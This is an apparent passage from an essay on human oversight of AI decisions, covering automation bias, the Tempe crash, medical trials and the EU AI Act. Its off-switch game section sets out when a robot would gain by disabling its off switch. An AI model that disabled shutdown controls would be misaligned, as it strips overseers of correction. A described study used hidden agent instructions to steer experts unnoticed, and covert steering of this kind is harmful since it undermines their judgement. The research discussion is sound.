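The formula above gives a rough idea of how much this mattered, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, which may not be quite true. With the hotel reviews, people had to settle about seven in ten disagreements correctly to match the AI, and they managed about six in ten. With the birds, they had to settle about six in ten correctly to match their own unaided score, and they managed nearly nine in ten. The bird-watchers were better at choosing, but they also had a lower threshold because they and the AI were closer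 in skill.

But a person doesn't always make better decisions with help from a weaker machine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in a Wisconsin court, where a judge decides whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to be released. A risk-assessment program recommended bail or release, and the researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge saw its recommendation. They analysed 1,891 hearings.

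Measuring mistakes was difficult because if a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved without it. The random assignment let the researchers compare the judge's error rates with and without the program, and put limits on how well the program would have done by itself. The program alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it would have demanded bail from more people who would not have offended. But the program's help didn't change the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendations in about 70% of hearings without seeing them, and about 76% after seeing them. The program used only age and criminal history, so it probably added little to what was in the judge's file. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such tools, likewise concludes that they have had modest effects at most on bail and sentencing decisions.

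### Did anyone get the chance to learn?

If the pair's success depends on knowing when to trust the machine, people need a way to learn this. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, examined how the experiments were run in the 74 papers from the first meta-analysis. The typical participant did about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never learned which answers were correct. Participants received this feedback in only 10 of the 74 papers. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, which requires long practice with quick and clear feedback, most participants had no chance to develop good intuitions about the AI.

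Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its advice. When people got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got both, the combination appeared to do better (*g* = 0.30), but the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. A plausible reason is that feedback can teach people which explanations to believe, and without it an explanation may make bad advice more convincing.

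The link between feedback and synergy is still only a correlation. No experiment randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues had to compare papers that also differed in other ways. For example, researchers who gave feedback may have tended to choose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, which would have made synergy easier to achieve.

Vaccaro's team had recorded about a dozen other features of the experiments, such as the type of task. Berger's team added these to the analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. This check can't rule out that differences nobody recorded explain the result. The apparent gain is also based on only 24 effect sizes from four papers.

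One of those four papers gives a reason for caution. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed the data from 1,621 people. On average, people with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but almost entirely because they followed the AI when it was right. On every item that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. Feedback may have taught them that the AI was generally worth following, but it didn't teach them to spot the AI's mistakes.

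### Trials with newer AI systems

Recent medical trials have paired doctors with much stronger systems. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. The doctors could name up to three diagnoses for each case. Those without AI included the right diagnosis 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

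The doctors lost those 20 points mainly by keeping wrong answers when GPT-5 was right, not by trusting it blindly. In 178 responses the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and the doctors corrected fewer than half of them (85). When GPT-5's suggestion was wrong, they changed only 1 of their 69 correct answers to a wrong one.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, doctors using AI came closer to matching the AI alone. The researchers set up a version of GPT-4 to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on the disagreements. The 70 doctors averaged 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's view, and 85% when they saw the AI's view first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the doctors' scores with AI, although the researchers scored only 30 of its answers.

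The order also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion, because the two then make the same mistakes and have fewer disagreements to learn from.

In a third trial, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that general practitioners had referred to specialists. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, found that access to an AI chatbot improved the plans, but that many AI systems still scored higher alone. Doctors who used the chatbot sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and left out many of its good recommendations. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have outscored both the ones they wrote and the chatbot's. The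 doctors therefore knew useful things that the AI had missed, but they didn't achieve the synergy that was possible.

Some recent experiments have found that people and AI together do better than either alone. Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger AI, GPT-4o, got 71% alone, and the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39%. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised it by about 16, so people working with either AI did better than people alone or that AI alone. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone.

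Conversation may explain why these results differ from those with one-way advice, since a person can question an answer or supply a missing step. People who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, though they were no better at solving problems alone. But conversation doesn't guarantee a gain. The doctors in the treatment-plan trial could also talk to their AI, and those who sent more messages did no better. Outside medicine, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a stock-ordering experiment in which a person and an AI together scored about 10% above the better of the two, averaged over three scenarios.

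### What average accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is only one reason to pair a person with a machine. AI drafts may halve the time cardiologists need to read heart scans without making the reports worse, according to Buzby (2026), *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*. But the usual argument for keeping a person involved is that it helps prevent disasters, which average results can hide.

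A person and a machine working together can make more mistakes than the machine alone and still do less harm. Suppose the machine alone makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and 10 of them are disasters that each do as much harm as 100 ordinary mistakes. Counting an ordinary mistake as one unit of harm, the total is 190 + 1,000 = 1,190 units. If the pair makes 300 mistakes but only 2 are disasters, the total is 298 + 200 = 498 units, less than half as much. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this argument for fields such as radiology and bail, provided that people do prevent the rare disasters.

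The evidence on that condition is mixed. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate the possible harm from thousands of medical actions, then tested AI systems on 100 cases and variants of them. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a vital test. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch, because a doctor can see a dangerous prescription on the screen and reject it but has to think of a missing test unprompted.

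The machine can also prevent some of the person's worst errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI help made very low scores less common, although scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after doctors consulted it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing an AI's answer and sources, and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. An accuracy score gives each of these changes equal weight, even if one of the 23 was a missed melanoma. Trials of this size also provide little evidence about very rare errors. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases has about a 78% chance of never appearing in the 254 cases that Everett and colleagues analysed.

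People don't necessarily have the advantage in unusual cases either. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, AI suggestions raised senior doctors' accuracy from 59% to 83% and less senior doctors' from 42% to 69%. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) likewise describes AI help as an equaliser for rare diseases, where unaided doctors are least reliable. An AI may have learned from hundreds of articles that mention a disease a doctor sees once in a career.

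A truly new situation is different, because neither partner has seen anything like it. Researchers have hardly tested pairs in such situations, partly because they need to know the right answer to score anyone. All 370 effect sizes in the first meta-analysis came from laboratory or online experiments, where the person and the machine typically worked from the same prepared material. This removes one of the person's main advantages. Petrov could draw on what he knew about nuclear strategy, and a doctor on the ward can examine the patient again, but a participant who has only the written case can do neither.

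## Why do people miss a machine's mistakes, and what helps?

A hospital that accepts slightly worse average results to avoid disasters relies on its doctors to catch the machine's worst errors. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision since the days of analogue control rooms, and many of their findings are discouraging. People often miss errors because of the job itself, so hiring better people doesn't necessarily help.

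### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how designers tended to see the operators of industrial plants as unreliable and automated whatever they could. The operators kept the tasks that nobody knew how to automate and gained two new ones, watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After only watching for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. But operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires better than average skill. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned as manual operators,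 and that their successors would never acquire them.

Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this an impossible task. If the computer weighs more factors and works faster than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, although the company bought the computer because it didn't think human judgement was good enough.

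That seems too strong as a general claim, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A driver can see that a suggested route leads to the wrong town without being able to calculate the best one. Her argument works best where checking an answer takes as much skill as finding it, as in reading a scan. It rests more on reasoning than on measurement, but later experiments have tested several parts of it.

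### Watching for rare errors

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face and report its occasional double jumps, which stood in for faint signals on a radar screen. They missed about one jump in six in the first half-hour, and more than one in four after that. Bainbridge cites this work to support her claim that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

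Mackworth's volunteers had about two dozen jumps to find each hour. Suppose a doctor checks 30 cases an hour from software that makes a serious error once in 500 cases. The doctor will see one such error about every 17 hours of work, and every case in between makes checking seem unnecessary.

Some plants made operators log readings to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm is better, although somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Good automation can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks, a controller can hold the level steady by letting in more and more water, and the operator sees nothing unusual until the inlet valve is fully open and the level drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

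### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in 2019.

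According to the board, the software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements and began predicting her path again. It recognized that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, because false alarms could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the test software was driving.

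The operator had spent about a third of the trip looking at a phone, looked up about a second before the impact, and braked only after it. The board concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

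Mackworth's volunteers were trying to pay attention, so an operator who picks up a phone is not quite comparable to them. The crash is better evidence about Uber than about the limits of human attention. Uber's engineers could accept a delay in braking partly because an operator was there to intervene, but nobody was checking that the operator did.

### Losing track and losing skill

The out-of-the-loop problem has a short-term form and a long-term one. In the short term, a person who has only been watching doesn't know enough about what is happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. They needed to form expectations about where the process was heading, which the dials didn't show directly. Someone who must take over at once has to act without those expectations. When a self-driving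 car needs help on the motorway, its driver has only a few seconds to form them.

Over the long term, relying on a machine can lead to deskilling, where people get worse at doing the task without it. In a 2025 study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for this in Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared only examinations that doctors carried out without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

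This is a worrying drop among experienced doctors, but the study was observational. The two periods had different patients, and other things in the clinics may have changed too. It would also be surprising for doctors to lose so much skill so quickly. Perhaps they had instead become less attentive without the AI's prompts, which would be easier to reverse.

If the AI is reliable and always available, deskilling may matter as little as the decline of mental arithmetic after the pocket calculator. It matters much more if the hospital is counting on its doctors to notice the AI's mistakes.

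### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, affects experts as well as beginners. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers with the software than without it. They had the most to lose from relying on it because they would have found more of the cancers it missed.

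Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the doctors got the normal recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

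Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning. Doctors with the normal recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with the flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points.

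Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. The trial can't settle this, because no group received the same wrong advice from a colleague or a textbook. It also had no group working without advice, and the comparison group had good recommendations for all six cases. Some of the gap may therefore come from good advice the doctors didn't get, rather than from harm done by the errors.

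The objection matters little to a hospital deciding whether its doctors can catch the AI's errors, because the errors got through either way. It matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, warning them might help, but if they are simply bad at discarding a plausible wrong suggestion, they need some way of telling which suggestions to doubt.

### The first answer on the table

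Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one hears, whoever gives it. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience but stayed as close to those prices as the students did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it.

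Orson Xu and colleagues tested nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care doctors, with an AI tool for skin conditions that explained its answers in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, these explanations improved the public's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, but they too became more likely to defer to it if they saw its answer before forming their own.

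The tasks in these experiments had right answers, but much expert work consists of choices with more than one defensible answer, where a reviewer has no error to find. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, an AI agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) tested that assumption with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out whether an advisory service had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive, and whether the cooperative should extend or end the service. They had to make four decisions about method, such as whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare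 or per dollar of operating costs.

In the experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

The participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip determined that option, so people who ignored the agent would have chosen it half the time. The agent's preference therefore seems to have decided about 72% of the choices, and in another 14% participants would have chosen the same option anyway. Even participants who had already taken a position switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed.

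Few people seemed aware of how much the agent had influenced them. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

The agent's influence on the recommendation was less clear. A separate coin flip determined which recommendation the agent would favour, and it shifted participants' choices by only 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But the four earlier coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating. If the result holds up, the outcome may be mostly settled before a person who makes only the final decision gets involved.

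The experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary use, because the researchers told the agent to take a side and the participants were new to farming. But agents have preferences even without such instructions. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side made the same five choices in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same agent, they could reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

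These findings don't mean that the specialists should have worked alone. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. The agent greatly improved the parts of the work that someone could check, but it also took over the choices that nobody could mark as right or wrong.

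### A machine that gets worse during the day

In most experiments, the AI performs equally well throughout. But one reason to keep a human involved is that a reliable machine may start to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*.

The 48 participants listened to recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they thought was a working AI. The researchers describe them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but the researchers had chosen its answers by hand. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and wrong for all of the last ten. For those last ten, the researchers also showed the visual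 display of a different recording with each sound, as a further sign that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then change their minds. Designers call this second approach cognitive forcing, and hope it makes people think for themselves.

Participants' average accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the AI was at its best, they did worse than the AI would have alone. After it declined, they did better than the AI but worse than people judging without it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, still only 37.5% reported the decline.

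In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 52%, while those who saw it first scored 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The first group's initial answers had not become less accurate as the AI declined, but participants abandoned too many reasonable ones. Their confidence in those initial answers also fell without good reason.

Some of this deference was sensible, given what the participants had been told. Suppose a doctor is right about 80% of heart sounds and believes the AI is right about 96%, with mistakes unrelated to the doctor's own. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the doctor wrong (0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192) or the reverse (0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032). The odds are six to one in the AI's favour, so the doctor should usually defer to the AI.

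The doctor should also notice when disagreements become too common. If the doctor is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, they disagree in a share *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a* of cases. For ten heart sounds, that gives:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements, doctor 80% accurate | Disagreements, doctor 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 60% | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
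| 0% | 8.0 | 6.5 |

The better doctor sees a clear change by the last block, when eight disagreements in ten would be very unlikely if the AI were still 96% accurate. The weaker doctor sees a slow drift that could easily be bad luck. In the middle blocks, neither doctor has much evidence, because the trials didn't reveal the correct answers. The participants' failure to notice a fall from 90% to 60% is therefore more forgivable than their failure to notice a fall to zero.

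A real malfunction could be easier or harder to catch than the one in the experiment. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or check other vital signs, whereas these participants had only a recording. But they saw only 40 cases, and a doctor might trust the AI more after it had worked well for months. Many of the participants were inexperienced, though experience didn't affect the results. Tiredness could have contributed to the fall because the blocks came in a fixed order, but the initial answers of the group who judged first stayed steady, which makes this less likely.

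### What might help

Requiring people to judge before they see the machine's answer has had mixed results. It reduced deference in the skin study and overreliance in the experiment with the sick aliens, but it did not improve accuracy with heart sounds. An independent answer helps only if the person has some reason to keep it when the machine disagrees.

A warning attached to the particular case could supply that reason. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial from Qazi's group, in which 72 AI-trained doctors were given six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light and a rating for each recommendation, averaged from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6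 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is encouraging, but the trial doesn't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other AI models to spot. When ChatGPT makes a mistake on its own, perhaps because the medical literature is misleading, the other models may make the same mistake and show a green light. A doctor who has learned to rely on the traffic light would be even less likely to look further.

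For choices without a right answer, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view before giving their own. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) proposes standing instructions for the agent to point out each such choice and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These ideas address the problem that the agent mostly argued for one option and participants often didn't ask about the other. The study didn't test either idea.

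Feedback on outcomes may also help, though the evidence so far is only correlational. Feedback can be slow to arrive, but a hospital could at least tell radiologists the results of cases where they disagreed with the software.

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice at work.

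In a hospital, switching off a good AI for practice could also harm the patients examined that day. Asking doctors to judge first and then showing them the AI's answer avoids most of this risk, but takes more of their time. Schlicker and colleagues think this approach may help preserve diagnostic skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their experiment.

Supervisors can also plant test errors to keep people alert and to measure how many errors they catch. Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and tells the screener about each one soon afterwards. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. That seems a fair objection to frequent fake errors, but less so to a few, if supervisors tell people in advance to expect them and reveal each one immediately.

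Such tests would let a hospital estimate its reviewers' catch rate. If they catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is about 60%, with a margin of roughly 14 percentage points either way. A hospital whose software makes serious errors in 2% of cases could then expect serious errors to get past the reviewers in about 0.8% of cases, provided the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The hospital would also need to keep planted errors from affecting any patient's treatment.

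Some failures are hard to notice for a person handling individual cases. If software's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, a doctor who sees 50 cases can expect four errors instead of two, but would see four or more about one time in seven even if the rate had stayed at 4%. A hospital that tracks 5,000 cases can expect 400 errors instead of 200, an increase far too large to be chance. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for detecting malfunctions, using tools that track changes across many patients.

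This is probably the most useful remedy for a gradual decline like the one in the heart-sound experiment. Disagreements between doctors and software can serve as an early warning before anyone knows who was right. The warning works only if doctors record their own answers before seeing the software's, because if they adopt its answer, there is no disagreement to count. Monitoring after the fact also can't protect the first patients whose cases the software gets wrong.

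### What the law asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

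The duties were due to apply in August 2026, but McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, writes that most global companies now have until December 2027. The European Commission's proposal to delay the rules set a date of August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

The participants in the heart-sound experiment met many of these conditions on paper. They knew what data the developers had supposedly trained the AI on and how accurate it was, and they could override every answer, but most still missed a total failure. The doctors in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training, probably more than many overseers will get, and they still did worse when the AI was wrong. Telling people about automation bias doesn't seem to help them much in resisting it.

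A defender of Article 14 could reply that it puts much of the burden on the system's design, and that a regulator could use the word "effectively" to demand warnings for doubtful cases, or tests showing that overseers catch errors. Such requirements would fit the evidence much better than just requiring a trained person to be present. McClune complains that nobody says exactly how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the rules, so it is too early to know which reading will prevail.

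An overseer who is allowed to override a machine may also have good reasons not to. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice trials in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Mock jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed than if the AI had missed it too. When the AI had flagged it, 72.9% sided with the patient over the brain bleed and 78.7% over the cancer.

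The jurors had a point, since a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has ignored evidence that a radiologist working without the AI never had. But if real juries reason the same way, they will worsen the double bind that Woods described, because radiologists will find it safer to follow the AI's warning and order another scan. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, and his colleagues have also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have time to do it.

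The American Medical Association wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. At present, the person using the machine tends to get the blame. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

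## Should people stay until the machine's limits are understood?

Reviewers miss many of a machine's mistakes and sometimes add their own. Even so, many researchers want people to keep a working part in important decisions, at least while a machine is new. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The machine fails in ways that nobody has mapped yet.
2. Some of those failures would be severe or irreversible.
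3. A person in the loop catches some of them.
4. Removing the person is hard to undo.
5. People should therefore stay in the loop until somebody has mapped the failures.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Review takes time and money, and a reviewer who stops some bad decisions will also block some good ones. The argument must also assume that the failures people catch matter more than all the drawbacks of involving them. Most of the disagreement is about that assumption, and the answer is likely to differ between a missile battery and a program that sorts holiday photos.

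### Two defences

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies are giving AI agents too much independence too early. Agents built on language models sometimes invent facts and present them as convincingly as true ones. They may also misread a vague instruction and act on the misreading. When an agent does harm, existing law leaves unclear whether the developer, the company using the agent or somebody else is responsible. A person who works with the agent can correct it, explain what the task is for and take charge when the stakes are high.

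Zou and colleagues write the trade-off as a formula:

*usefulness* = *value of a success* × *success rate* − *cost of people* − *cost of errors*

The best amount of human involvement is whatever makes the total largest. The formula has no numbers in it, so it shows what the two sides disagree about without settling it. They accept that the best amount will fall as AI improves, so theirs is a true "until" argument. Some of their evidence is already dated. GPT-5 alone far outscored a group made up mostly of kidney specialists on difficult written cases, so a general claim that AI is unreliable is no longer enough to justify keeping a doctor in charge of a diagnosis.

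Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ask for something more permanent. They rank AI agents on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program; at the third, it picks a tool and its settings; at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, beyond any limits set in advance. They reviewed research, industry surveys and product marketing, and listed benefits and risks under 14 values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy brought some benefits, including less work for the user, but the risks to privacy, safety and security grew as people gave up control.

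The clearest example from Mitchell and colleagues is security. At the lower four levels, developers decide which code an agent can run, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can open a breach that no developer foresaw. On safety, they point out that steps can look harmless individually but combine into something dangerous. That is a good reason to worry about agents, but it also weakens the case for controlling them by approving one step at a time.

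Their survey is based on reasoning and doesn't measure how fast the risks grow. A risk can rise with every level and still be small at the highest. Their historical example is more concrete. In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Like Petrov three years later, they had information that didn't come from the faulty machine.

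Mitchell and her colleagues say that humans should always keep some control, even over an AI with general human-level abilities. So better evidence about the machine may never satisfy them, though it would eventually satisfy Zou's team.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out mathematically when a machine has reason to accept human control. Their game has one robot and one person. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the person, but it has only an uncertain estimate of what that is. It moves first and has three options:

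- act at once, which gives the person no chance to intervene
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off.

Let *U* be the action's true value to the person, and let being switched off count as 0. If the robot acts at once, its expected payoff is the average of the values of *U* it considers possible. If it waits, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so the outcome is worth *U* or 0, whichever is greater. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The robot then has no motive to disable its off switch.

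This result depends on the robot being uncertain and on the person's choices reflecting what the action is worth. A robot that is already certain gains nothing by deferring to the person, and does worse whenever the person chooses wrongly. A person who presses the switch at random gives the robot no information. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

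If the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

Δ = *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*

Here *r* is how strongly the person's approval responds to the real worth of the action, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the robot is very uncertain and the person is discerning, Δ is positive and the robot should wait. Δ is negative if the robot is confident and the person often overrules it for no good reason.

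Later work supports the main point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too sure of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot facing a person of limited rationality will leave the off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

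Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want can't pick a useful action to propose. The loss grows with the number of possible actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

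In the game, the robot's own estimate determines whether it waits, but a machine with an undiscovered fault may give a wrong estimate with high confidence. An organisation that keeps people involved because it distrusts the machine's judgement therefore can't rely on the machine alone to determine when to consult them.

### How good must the reviewer be?

An organisation can use the same game to work out whether a reviewer is worth having. Suppose a good action is worth +10, a bad one is worth −20, and 30% of the machine's proposed actions are bad. Without a reviewer, the average value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per proposed action. A perfect reviewer, who blocks every bad action and allows every good one, raises the average to 7.

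If the reviewer makes the wrong choice in a share *e* of cases, whether the action is good or bad, the average becomes 7 × (1 − *e*) − 6 × *e*, or 7 − 13*e*. That stays above 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%, so even a reviewer only slightly better than a coin toss is worth having.

If only 2% of the actions are bad, the machine earns 9.4 alone and a perfect reviewer raises that to just 9.8. The reviewer must now be wrong less than about 4% of the time, because nearly all the actions are good and each mistaken refusal throws away 10. More generally, if *b* is the share of bad actions, *G* the gain from a good one and *L* the loss from a bad one, review improves on a machine that is worth using alone when

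*e* < *bL* / (*bL* + (1 − *b*)*G*)

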